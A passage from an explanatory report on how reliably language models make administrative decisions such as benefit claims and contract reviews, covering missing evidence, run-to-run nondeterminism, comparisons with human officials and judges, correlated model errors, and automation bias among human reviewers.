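The tool also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000, ProPublica reported. In some cases the model had taken an irrelevant number from the page, and in others the software had given it an outdated version of the contract. The correct values were available in a public database. The false values add up to about $37 billion, and anyone who sorted the contracts by value would have seen more than a thousand identical entries.

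Missing evidence explains only part of what went wrong. The tool flagged several contracts for internet service, and the model had correctly identified what at least one of them was for. It recommended cancelling that contract because internet access was several steps removed from "direct patient care", which Lavingia's instruction told it to protect. Sending the whole contract wouldn't have changed that recommendation. The instruction also told the model to judge whether prices were reasonable, without giving it any prices for comparison.

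The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and it is hard to tell how much harm this did. By June 2025, ProPublica had found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used to develop cancer treatments. That doesn't prove the VA cancelled them because of the tool.

VA staff told ProPublica that they sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract that DOGE wanted to cut, and an internal email limited them to 255 characters. But this was before Lavingia arrived. The VA says its contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times.

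Lavingia accepts that the tool made mistakes, and says VA staff later corrected the contract values. He put the munchable contracts at the top of a list and gave it to VA employees. He says nobody cancelled a contract without human review. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica.

He also blames the deadline, with some justification. The VA has 76,000 contracts, so reviewing them all in 30 days would mean reading more than 2,500 a day. A tool that only decided which contracts to read first could have been useful, even with a fairly high error rate. But putting "munchable" contracts at the top of a list already suggests what to do with them.

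### Repairing the evidence

The clearest sign of missing evidence is that the decision changes when the tester adds the missing page. Other signs are blank fields, explanations that contain the word "assuming", and repeated values in a column where every case should differ.

For every decision, the office should keep an exact copy of what the software sent to the model. Without one, it can't tell whether the model overlooked a letter or the software never sent it. Where possible, the software should take facts such as income and date of birth from existing records instead of asking a model to find them in a document. If a required fact is missing, the software should stop and pass the case to a person. This last check takes little work to add and would have caught the ceiling lifts case.

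### Why the same file can get two answers

If the instruction is clear and the evidence complete, the remaining possible cause is the model or the software that runs it. Some of the variation between runs is deliberate, because the software picks each token partly at random. The temperature setting controls how strongly the pick favours the more probable tokens. Before picking, the software raises each token's probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

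Suppose only two answers are possible, and the model gives "approve" 70% and "refuse" 30%.

| Temperature | Approve | Refuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 3% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

Setting the temperature to zero helps if the more probable answer is right. But if the model has a 70% chance of refusing an eligible applicant, a temperature of zero makes the refusal certain.

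Even at zero, the same file can produce different answers, because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant figures and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and the second 0.4 disappears in the same way. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

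A language model does an enormous number of additions for every token. To save money, the company running it processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds the numbers, which can slightly change the totals. These differences usually don't matter, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token builds on that choice. An applicant's result can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

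In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave one model the same request 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. When they rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition didn't depend on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix slowed the model, and customers who rent a model over the internet usually can't apply it.

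Those answers were long, which gave them many chances to diverge. A one-word decision has far fewer, unless the model writes out pages of reasoning first. This may partly explain why temperature-zero tests of short answers, such as the one on consumer complaints, found changes in only a few per cent of cases.

Rewording a file is a different problem, because it changes the input. The model calculates its answer from the exact words, rather than first extracting the facts and then applying the rule to them. It has also learned from text in which the way people write often correlates with how things turn out for them. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't help, because the model still does a different calculation for each wording. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2025) cites earlier studies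 that found the same thing in practice.

The order of the rule and the applicant's letter matters for a related reason. When most language models process a word, they can use only the words before it. A rule placed before the letter can therefore affect how the model processes every line of the letter, while a rule placed after it cannot. Neither order is always better, but an office should choose one, test it and keep to it.

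### Good at hard cases and bad at easy ones

Random variation can't explain Ela's refusal, because the model refuses her on every run. Errors like this are surprising mainly because people expect skill at hard tasks to come with skill at easy ones. If an accountant can sort out a complicated inheritance, you can safely assume they can add up a column of wages.

*Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Lexin Zhou and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) tested several families of language models on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. The larger and more heavily trained models got more questions right overall and, like people, did worse on harder ones. But users couldn't rely on them completely at any level of difficulty, even the easiest. They were also more likely than earlier models to give a plausible wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

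Those models are now several generations old, and current ones can do the addition, but their performance is uneven on other tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra can both do work that most people couldn't, yet Claude Opus 4.7 missed almost half of the hidden impossibilities in the car-wash test, and GPT-6 Astra was consistently wrong on some of the contract questions.

One likely reason for the unevenness is that different things are easy for models and for people. Developers train models heavily on exam questions, mathematics and computer code, partly because a program can check the answers. Hardly anyone writes down that you need your car with you at a car wash, because everybody knows it. Staff at a benefits office have plenty of unwritten knowledge like this, such as the fact that someone paid in cash may not have a payslip.

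*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), by Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan, compared people's expectations of models with the models' real performance. Participants saw how a model had done on one question and said whether this changed their view of how it would do on another. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to give them, because their successes had encouraged people to trust them on questions they would get wrong.

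A demonstration can mislead a manager for the same reason. If the model correctly handles an applicant with three jobs and a foreign pension, the manager may see no need to test simple claims. But simple claims may well be more common, and errors on them would affect more people.

Newer models don't seem to be improving on this as quickly as their test scores suggest. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues tested whether 14 models, running as agents, gave the same result on repeated runs, coped with small changes, failed in predictable ways and avoided serious harm when they failed. They found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

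Because agents take many steps, they have more chances to go wrong than a model that makes a single decision. If each of five steps succeeds 98% of the time, all five succeed only about 90% of the time. So an office that uses a model for one narrow decision may see better results than these. It still shouldn't assume that next year's model won't make the same errors as the current one.

### Training a model to be consistent

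Several of the repairs described so far also reduce inconsistency. A clear definition leaves fewer borderline cases, a fixed format prevents accidental changes in wording and order, and majority voting reduces random variation. Developers can also train a model directly for consistency, as Prabhune and colleagues did in December 2025.

Prabhune and colleagues started from group relative policy optimisation. In this method, the model writes several answers, a program scores each one, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely. The group is usually several attempts at one question. They instead grouped different versions of the same question, such as two requests for advice on where to take a master's degree in AI, one from "a boy" and one from "a girl". Answers scored higher if they were informative and stayed stable across the versions.

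After this training, the model's recommendations about jobs and investments varied less. But it was a version of Llama 3 with about a billion parameters, far smaller than the models most organisations would use. The results are encouraging for advice of this kind, though they are weak evidence about decisions on benefits or medical care.

There is also a limit to what this method aims for. It tries to keep the amount of information in the answers as equal as possible:

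Var(H₁, H₂, …, Hₖ) ≈ 0

Here each H is the information content of the answer to one version of the question, and Var is the variance, which measures how far the values spread. Two answers can contain equal amounts of information and still recommend different jobs. Prabhune and colleagues deliberately left correctness out of the formula because they were working on advice that has no single correct answer.

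A benefits claim has a correct answer, so the office would need to reward accuracy as well as consistency. For 10,000 of the eligible applicants, its model approves each claim in eight runs out of ten. Training could bring the flip rate to zero by making the model always approve these applicants, which would cut wrongful refusals from 6,000 to 4,000. It could also do so by making the model always refuse them, which would raise wrongful refusals to 14,000.

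A more dependable fix is to give the model less to decide. The model could find the applicant's income and address in the file and quote the lines they came from, and ordinary software could then apply the rule. The software's step would be as consistent and as easy to trace as an old scoring formula. The model could still misread a letter, and this approach works only for rules that someone can write as a formula. A rule that depends on whether someone made "reasonable efforts" to find work would still need judgement.

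Some errors will remain after every repair, and the office then has to decide who should handle those cases. Neither repair helped 20 of the applicants in the table. Suppose 15 of them, like Ela, are paid in cash. The office could stop using the model for applicants paid in cash and have officials decide all 1,000 of their claims, which would cost $25,000 a year. At their usual error rate, the officials would wrongly refuse about 30 of the 600 eligible applicants, whereas the model refuses all 600.

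## Comparing the model with the people it would replace

Handing those 1,000 claims to officials helps only because the officials make fewer mistakes on them. An organisation shouldn't take this for granted, since people are inconsistent too. When the benefits office runs its model twice on the same cases, the decision changes in 3.2% of them. The office can't tell whether its officials are more consistent than that until it knows how often two of them would disagree about the same file.

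### Measuring the officials

The office probably doesn't know, because normally only one official decides each file. To find out, it could give each of 500 of the randomly chosen files from its test of the model to three officials who didn't help settle the right answers. This would cost $37,500. The officials should work at their usual speed, mixing the test files with their ordinary work, because people who know they are being tested may take more care.

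Applicants can't choose who opens their file, so the differences between officials are what matter to them. Giving the same file to several officials is therefore a more useful test than asking one official to decide it twice.

Suppose any two officials disagree on 7% of files. The model is then more than twice as consistent as the officials, yet it is still less accurate (92% against 95%). Each official is wrong on 5% of files, so the share on which both are wrong is:

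(5% + 5% − 7%) / 2 = 1.5%

By the same calculation, two runs of the model, which is wrong 8% of the time, would both be wrong in 6.4% of cases. So a second official would get right 70% of the cases that the first got wrong, while a second run of the model would correct only 20% of its mistakes.

### Bias and noise

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein (2021) gave the best-known account of this problem in their book *Noise*. They divide the error in a set of judgements into bias, which is the average error, and noise, which is the scatter around that average. For numerical judgements, the two add up as squares:

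mean squared error = bias² + noise²

This is because each error is the bias plus the difference between that judgement and the average judgement. The squared error is therefore the bias squared, plus the difference squared, plus twice the product of the two. The differences average to zero, so the product term does too, and the mean squared error is bias² plus the average squared difference, which is noise².

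Suppose an applicant should receive $500 a month. Five officials each calculate the award, and a model calculates it five times.

| | Awards | Bias | Noise² | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Officials | $440, $480, $500, $520, $560 | $0 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Model | $440, $445, $450, $455, $460 | −$50 | 50 | 2,550 |

The model is much more consistent than the people it would replace, but its total error is about 60% larger, so an office that looked only at consistency would choose the less accurate option.

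However, if the office discovers that the model's awards are always about $50 too low, it can add $50 to each one. The model's mean squared error then falls to 50, far below the officials'. A similar adjustment wouldn't help the officials, because their average is already right. The correction only works if the model is wrong by a similar amount in every case. Adding $50 to every award wouldn't help if the model's awards were too low only for people who are paid in cash.

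Kahneman and his co-authors also distinguish three sources of noise. Some officials are stricter than others on every file, some are strict only about particular kinds of applicant, and the same official may decide differently on a different day. These differences don't cancel out. If one person gets $60 too much and another $60 too little, the office has made two mistakes, even though its total spending is correct.

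The formula treats overpayment and underpayment as equally bad, and it counts a $100 error as four times as bad as a $50 one. An office might reasonably consider underpayment worse, since someone who is paid too little can lose their home.

### How much professionals disagree

Kahneman and his co-authors had underwriters at an insurance company set premiums for the same cases. The company's executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55%, so if one underwriter set a premium of $9,500, another might set one of $16,700.

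Judges can be as inconsistent as a model. *Noise* describes a 1981 study in which 208 US federal judges proposed sentences for 16 invented cases. All the judges agreed on whether to impose a prison term in only three cases. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges chosen at random differed by an average of 3.8 years on the same case. The study predates the federal sentencing guidelines, which Congress ordered partly to reduce such differences.

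*Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) examined real asylum decisions and found that Colombians applying in the Miami immigration court had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another. The judges didn't decide identical files, so differences between the cases may explain some of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain a gap that large among applicants from one country in one court.

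An applicant facing that court might well prefer a model that flips its decision in a few per cent of cases. A model is also much easier to check. The benefits office could run its 500 test files 100 times each for $25,000, which is less than it would pay three officials to decide them once. When the office finds a bias in the model, it can correct the bias in one place for every later applicant, whereas retraining 100 officials will change each of them a little differently.

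### Judges and models on the same case

A few researchers have given models the same cases as professionals. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. They varied whether a precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the briefs made the defendant look sympathetic. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more, but it had no detectable effect.

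Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o and compared its decisions with those of the 31 judges. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but the defendant's portrayal did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern.

In a second experiment, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case in which they first had to work out which jurisdiction's law applied. Their paper, *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions. In a later summary under the same title, Spamann and Klerman (2023) said the decisions were less predictable than they had expected, even under seemingly clear rules. Models given a problem of this kind applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the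 University of Chicago Law School's report on an April 2026 lecture by Eric Posner.

This is good evidence that models can apply a stated legal rule more reliably than busy judges, at least in a tidy test case. The evidence on sentencing is harder to interpret. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' did. On the whole, the models' sentences were also closer to the judges' average than individual judges' sentences were, which the paper presents as a sign that the models may be more accurate.

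Nobody knows the correct sentence, so the study uses the judges' average as a minimal standard. A model can beat the judges on this standard and still be less accurate, contrary to the study's argument that such a model is closer to "any plausible ground truth". Suppose the judges average six years with a standard deviation of two, and the model always gives five. The model is closer to the average than a typical judge. But if the correct sentence is eight years, the judges' mean squared error is 8 (2² + 2²) and the model's is 9 (3²). If the correct sentence is four years, the model does far better than the judges. The study shows that the models were more consistent, but its benchmark can't show whether they were more accurate.

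A high correlation with a professional's marks can also hide a bias. University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* reports a very high correlation between the marks Posner and ChatGPT gave for a contracts exam. The correlation would have been perfect if ChatGPT had given every student ten marks fewer than Posner did. That gap wouldn't matter if the marks were used only to rank the students, but it would if there were a pass mark.

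NTU Singapore's *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions* describes a 2025 experiment that compared AI models with ordinary people on choices involving risk and trade-offs. The models often matched people's accuracy and repeated their decisions far more reliably on identical scenarios, but they often reacted more sharply to small changes in a scenario. A benefits office comparing a model with its officials should therefore test both on some reworded files as well as identical ones. Testing only identical files would probably make the model look better than it is.

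### When following the rule is a mistake

Posner and Saran (2025), in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Anthropic's Claude wrote and they lightly edited, don't conclude that GPT-4o would make a better judge. They point out that law students in the same war crimes experiment also followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character. They argue that experienced judges are presumably better at the job than students, so the model's resemblance to students would be a weakness. They tried asking the model to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and telling it to take sympathy into account, but its answers mentioned the sympathetic facts and then dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

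This argument has some merit. The precedent in the experiment was weak, so a model that gave it great weight may have misjudged its importance. Rules also don't anticipate every case. If a benefits rule requires officials to refuse anyone who misses an interview, most people would still want them to make an exception for an applicant who was in intensive care at the time.

But the experiments don't show that judges depart from rules because they are wise. Under the law, judges are usually supposed to ignore how likeable a defendant seems. The judges in the accident case showed no sign of favouring the more sympathetic party, although they leaned slightly towards plaintiffs. It is hard to see these results as reflecting a consistent lesson that judges have learned from experience.

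Exceptions can be unfair when only some officials make them. If one official in three would excuse a missed interview, the applicant's income depends on who opens the file. The office would do better to write the exception into the rule, so that either a model or an official could apply it to everyone. A model's consistency is much less of an advantage in decisions where nobody can write down the exceptions in advance.

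### Ranking homeless households

Deciding who gets scarce housing is one such task. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do it, using records from homelessness services in St. Louis. Caseworkers there have questionnaires that score how vulnerable each household is, but they can also use their own judgement.

In the first of two experiments, eight models chose which household in each of ten pairs should get longer-term housing with support and which should get an emergency shelter. Each model decided each pair ten times. An earlier study had given the same pairs to 458 members of the public. When the models saw only the basic facts about each household, their choices were fairly consistent from run to run, but much like the public, they favoured the household at higher risk of becoming homeless again in some pairs and the lower-risk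 one in others.

The models differed when given only risk predictions. GPT-3.5 nearly always chose the household at higher risk, while the other seven tended to choose the one at lower risk. Either policy can be defensible, depending on whether the aim is to help those in most danger or those most likely to stay housed. But a city should choose its policy openly rather than get one by default from a supplier.

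The second experiment used real questionnaires from 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. Pokharel and colleagues had a model compare about 40% of the possible pairs in each group, combined the results into a ranking, and then repeated the process. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Comparison | Llama-3-8B | DeepSeek 7B |
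| --- | --- | --- |
| First run with second run | 0.13 to 0.25 | 0.03 to 0.48 |
| Model with official vulnerability scores | −0.20 to 0.12 | 0.03 to 0.22 |

A household near the top of the first list could easily be near the bottom of the second. The models also did no better than the official scores at predicting who received intensive help. For single adults, the main official score ranked a household that got help above one that didn't about 69% of the time, compared with 62% for Llama and 51–52% for DeepSeek. For families and young people, the official scores and the models were all close to chance, partly because help depends on what housing is available that week.

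Pokharel and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models shouldn't replace caseworkers, and recommend hybrid systems with human oversight. The evidence against these two models is strong, but they are small and were already dated when the study came out, and a larger model might do much better. The researchers chose them because they could run them locally and keep the files confidential, a constraint that many agencies share.

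The study also lacks the human baseline that the benefits office would need. Nobody asked two caseworkers to rank the same 325 adults separately, so we don't know whether they would have agreed much more than the models did. There is some evidence that caseworkers' judgement is useful. Pokharel and colleagues cite earlier work by three of their team, which found that caseworkers sometimes favoured less vulnerable households, but that those households benefited more from intensive help.

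### The same mistake everywhere

Even if a model and a group of officials made the same number of mistakes, those mistakes would affect people differently. Suppose every eligible person whom the benefits office wrongly refuses applies again. If the officials' wrongful refusals follow the same pattern as their other mistakes, a second official would approve 2,100 of the 3,000 people whom officials had wrongly refused, leaving 900 without the benefit. The model would again refuse 4,400 of the 6,000 people it had wrongly refused. After the second application, the model would leave nearly five times as many eligible people without the benefit as the officials would, up from twice as many after the first.

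Buying models from several suppliers may not stop them from making the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

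Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others. People would probably also choose the same wrong answer more often than chance, and Kim and colleagues didn't measure how much. The finding that better models share more errors is more worrying, since organisations will want to buy the better models.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews (0.75²⁰). If all 20 used one model for the same job, 75% would get none. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants still got no interviews. Some of them may have been poor candidates whom any sensible employer would reject.

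A shared model is better for applicants in some ways. In a second simulation, where each job could go to only one person, applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better when every employer used the same model, because the applicants it favoured had more offers to choose from. People who could apply to only a few jobs were also at less of a disadvantage. Sending 30 applications instead of one made a person about seven times as likely to find a job when employers chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they all used one model. But employers that shared a model were less likely to hire the best-qualified people.

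### Would randomness help?

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) argue that turning someone down for an arbitrary reason isn't, by itself, morally wrong. An employer that interviews only people with purple shoelaces is being foolish, but it has no duty to applicants to pursue its own interests efficiently. It becomes wrong when many employers use the same arbitrary tool and it shuts someone out of a whole area of life, because exclusion on that scale needs a justification that an arbitrary reason can't provide.

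The first half of this argument doesn't apply to the benefits office. Creel and Hellman limit it to decisions without set criteria, such as most hiring and lending, and make exceptions for criminal justice and perhaps for employers that announce their criteria. Someone who meets the rule for a benefit is entitled to it, so even a single arbitrary refusal wrongs them. The second half does apply, especially if several agencies buy the same model.

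Creel and Hellman's remedy is to add randomness. For example, two hiring models might be equally accurate, but one always overlooks a good candidate called Juan and the other always overlooks Alice. If every employer uses the first model, Juan never gets an interview. If each employer picks one of the two at random, the chance that five employers in a row overlook him is 1 in 32. The employers lose nothing by choosing at random, because the models are equally accurate.

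This is a sensible idea for jobs, but it depends on finding accurate models that make different mistakes, which Kim and colleagues' results suggest may be hard. Raising one model's temperature is a poor substitute because it would mostly change borderline decisions, including ones the model usually gets right, and would do little for someone like Ela if the model was already almost certain to refuse her.

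Randomness would help the benefits office less. Suppose that, instead of always refusing the same 4,000 eligible people, the model refused each of 8,000 eligible people half the time. It would still wrongly refuse about 4,000 in the first round. If all of them applied again, about 2,000 would remain without the benefit, but if only one in ten did, about 3,800 would. Some ineligible people might also be approved on a second attempt. The office would do better to have an official decide the second application, since officials make different mistakes from one another and probably from the model.

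Randomness makes the most sense when help is scarce and no ranking can separate the people who need it. A homelessness service that used one of the small models from St. Louis would be running something close to a lottery without telling anyone. It could instead group households by broad level of need and draw lots openly within each group. In the lecture that the University of Chicago Law School reported, Posner said he would still want a person to "flip the coin" when a legal case is too close to call, because others could then dispute that person's choice.

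## What reviewers do with a machine's recommendation

If officials at the benefits office decided the model's 6,000 wrongful refusals from scratch, and found them no harder than other files, they would approve about 5,700 at their usual 5% error rate. The office hopes for only half that many corrections, because an official reviewing a refusal already knows what the model decided. Most experiments on this effect suggest that even half may be optimistic, although people in one real agency resisted a computer's mistakes surprisingly well.

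### From the cockpit to the clinic

Psychologists first described automation bias in aviation. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people do a simulated flight task that included watching instruments for problems. Some had a computer that also monitored the instruments and recommended what to do. It was very reliable but not perfect, and the people without it did better at the monitoring. Those who had it missed problems that it did not report, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when their training and accurate instruments contradicted the advice.

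*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes professional pilots in highly automated cockpits relying on the computer's cues instead of looking for information themselves. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and that training doesn't reliably prevent it.

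Doctors have made similar mistakes with real patients. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on AI in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart recordings that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in about a quarter of cases, and about 10% led to unnecessary drugs.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured how much experience helps. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

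| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists caught fewer than half of the wrong suggestions, a lower rate than the benefits office hopes for. However, the researchers invented the suggestions, and a hospital would be unlikely to keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time. The experiment shows how people respond to advice they think comes from an AI, but doesn't estimate how many errors a real product would cause.

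### Why people stop checking

The simplest explanation is that checking takes effort. The benefits office's model approves 56,000 applications, 2,000 of them wrongly, so an official would have to check 28 approvals on average to find one error. At 30 minutes a file, that's 14 hours of reading, nearly all of it spent confirming that the model was right. It's hard to stay attentive when mistakes are that rare. The model's refusals are wrong more often, about one time in seven, but an official would still spend nearly four hours finding each error.

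A more accurate model can leave more errors uncorrected if reviewers check its recommendations less carefully. Suppose officials catch half of the current model's 6,000 wrongful refusals, which leaves 3,000. A new model makes only 4,000, but the officials check less carefully and catch one in five. That leaves 3,200, so applicants are slightly worse off. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found signs of this in an experiment with recruiters, who put less effort into reading applications when they had better AI.

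People also learn to trust an adviser that keeps being right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer 30 reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which they had told which answer to argue for. In one experiment, the last discussion was about a question the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the model argued for the wrong answer. If the model had been right on the previous four questions, and the students had seen the correct answers, 67% of them gave up their correct answer. If it had been wrong all four times, 21% did.

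Finally, a reviewer who shares responsibility with a machine may feel less need to check it. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people showed less automation bias when they had to account for their decisions, and more when they were short of time or had a complex task. An official with three minutes for a complicated file is therefore poorly placed to question the model's recommendation. So is a clinician signing off one WISeR refusal after another, if there is little time for each.

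### Trained doctors and planted errors

A randomised trial run in Pakistan between June and August 2025 suggests that a short course doesn't solve this problem. The trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, describes 44 doctors who had each completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to check their output.

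The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside their usual references. The recommendations were free of errors for 22 doctors, while for the other 22 the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three doctors who didn't know which group a participant belonged to then scored the answers, giving credit for the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

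| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Score for the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The scores for the top diagnosis include half marks for a reasonable alternative, according to the trial's registry entry, reproduced by MedPath, so they aren't simply the share of cases that the doctors got right.

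The average also understates the effect, because half the cases in the second group had no planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on those cases, the errors lowered the doctors' reasoning scores on the other three by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the fall among those who did may have been larger.

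But advice that is wrong half the time is unusually bad. If the model erred in 8% of cases and each error still lowered scores by 28 points, the average loss would be only about two points, and good advice in the other 92% could easily outweigh that loss. The trial can't show whether it would, because every doctor could use ChatGPT. It also can't show whether doctors would be less careful if errors were rarer. A later trial with 72 doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether a prompt to think again would help.

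### Would a colleague's mistake do the same harm?

In a reply to the Pakistan trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that wrong information misleads doctors whatever its source. If a respected colleague had suggested the same wrong diagnoses, perhaps just as many doctors would have followed them. In that case, the trial measured the harm done by bad advice, and blaming a special tendency to trust machines would be misleading.

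This is a fair objection, and the trial has no control group that could answer it. Researchers could settle the question by giving written advice to four groups of doctors, two of which would get correct advice and two advice with errors. Within each pair, both groups would read the same advice, but one would be told it came from ChatGPT and the other that it came from an experienced colleague. If the errors lowered scores by 28 points in both cases, ChatGPT's errors misled doctors no more than a colleague's did. If they lowered scores by 28 points when the advice came from ChatGPT and 15 when it came from a colleague, the other 13 points would be automation bias in the strict sense. A fifth group with no advice would show how many of the mistakes doctors make anyway.

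In experiments on public administration in the Netherlands, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave participants the same prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that pointed the opposite way. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

Jones and colleagues got a different result when they compared GPT-4.5 with human advisers. Participants switched to the model's answer 83% of the time and to a person's answer 65% of the time. But the human advisers were ordinary people recruited online who wrote their own arguments, so the model may have been more persuasive simply because its arguments were better.

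Another of their experiments supports that explanation. Some students saw only a one-line message giving the AI assistant's answer without reasons. When that answer was wrong, 17% of them accepted it, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation with the assistant. If students were mainly deferring to the machine's authority, more of them should have accepted the one-line answer.

So Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu may well be right about the cause, but the cause makes little difference to someone like Ela. She is refused whether the official trusted the model because it was a machine or because it wrote a convincing paragraph.

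How the office should fix over-trust depends on its cause. If officials trust the model because it is a machine, reminding them that it makes mistakes may help. If its written reasons persuade them, the office might do better to withhold those reasons until officials have read the file.

### What doctors learn from their patients

Reviewers might correct themselves if they could see how their decisions turn out. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with 223 people recruited online who said they worked as doctors. Each participant saw 60 fictitious patients who had a fictitious disease. Participants read that an AI had classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. They decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately found out whether the patient had recovered.

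The AI's labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well for both groups in the first experiment and didn't work for anyone in the second.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recovery rate with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery rate without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
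| Doctors' rating of the drug for "highly sensitive" patients (0–100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Doctors' rating of the drug for "less sensitive" patients (0–100) | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, doctors who followed the labels partly created the evidence for them. They gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 65% of those patients would have recovered, compared with about 48% of the others. The AI would have looked right to anyone who compared only those two figures. To see that it was wrong, a doctor had to compare recovery rates among treated patients only. An office that investigates only the people flagged by a fraud model has a similar problem, because all the fraud it finds will be among those people.

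The first experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. On average, each doctor treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. With so few patients, the two recovery rates would typically differ by about 14 percentage points by chance alone. A doctor who first assumed the label meant something could reasonably still have thought so at the end.

The doctors' judgement in the second experiment is harder to excuse. On average, each doctor saw about 35 patients who took the drug and 25 who didn't. The two groups recovered at the same rate, yet the doctors rated the drug as moderately effective. But people often credit a useless treatment when most patients get better anyway, even without AI. The labels can explain the 20-point gap between the two ratings, but probably not why both were so far above zero.

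Vinas and colleagues also suggest that some deference may have been sensible, because the disease was unfamiliar and doctors learn to follow classification systems unless they have a strong reason not to. The objection to the Pakistan trial applies here too, because no group of doctors saw the same labels from a human expert.

In the first experiment, neither the doctors' stated attitudes to AI nor their views of this system's reliability had a clear effect on how often they gave the drug. A manager who picks reviewers because they sound sceptical of AI may therefore not get reviewers who rely on it less.

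### Feedback can help or backfire

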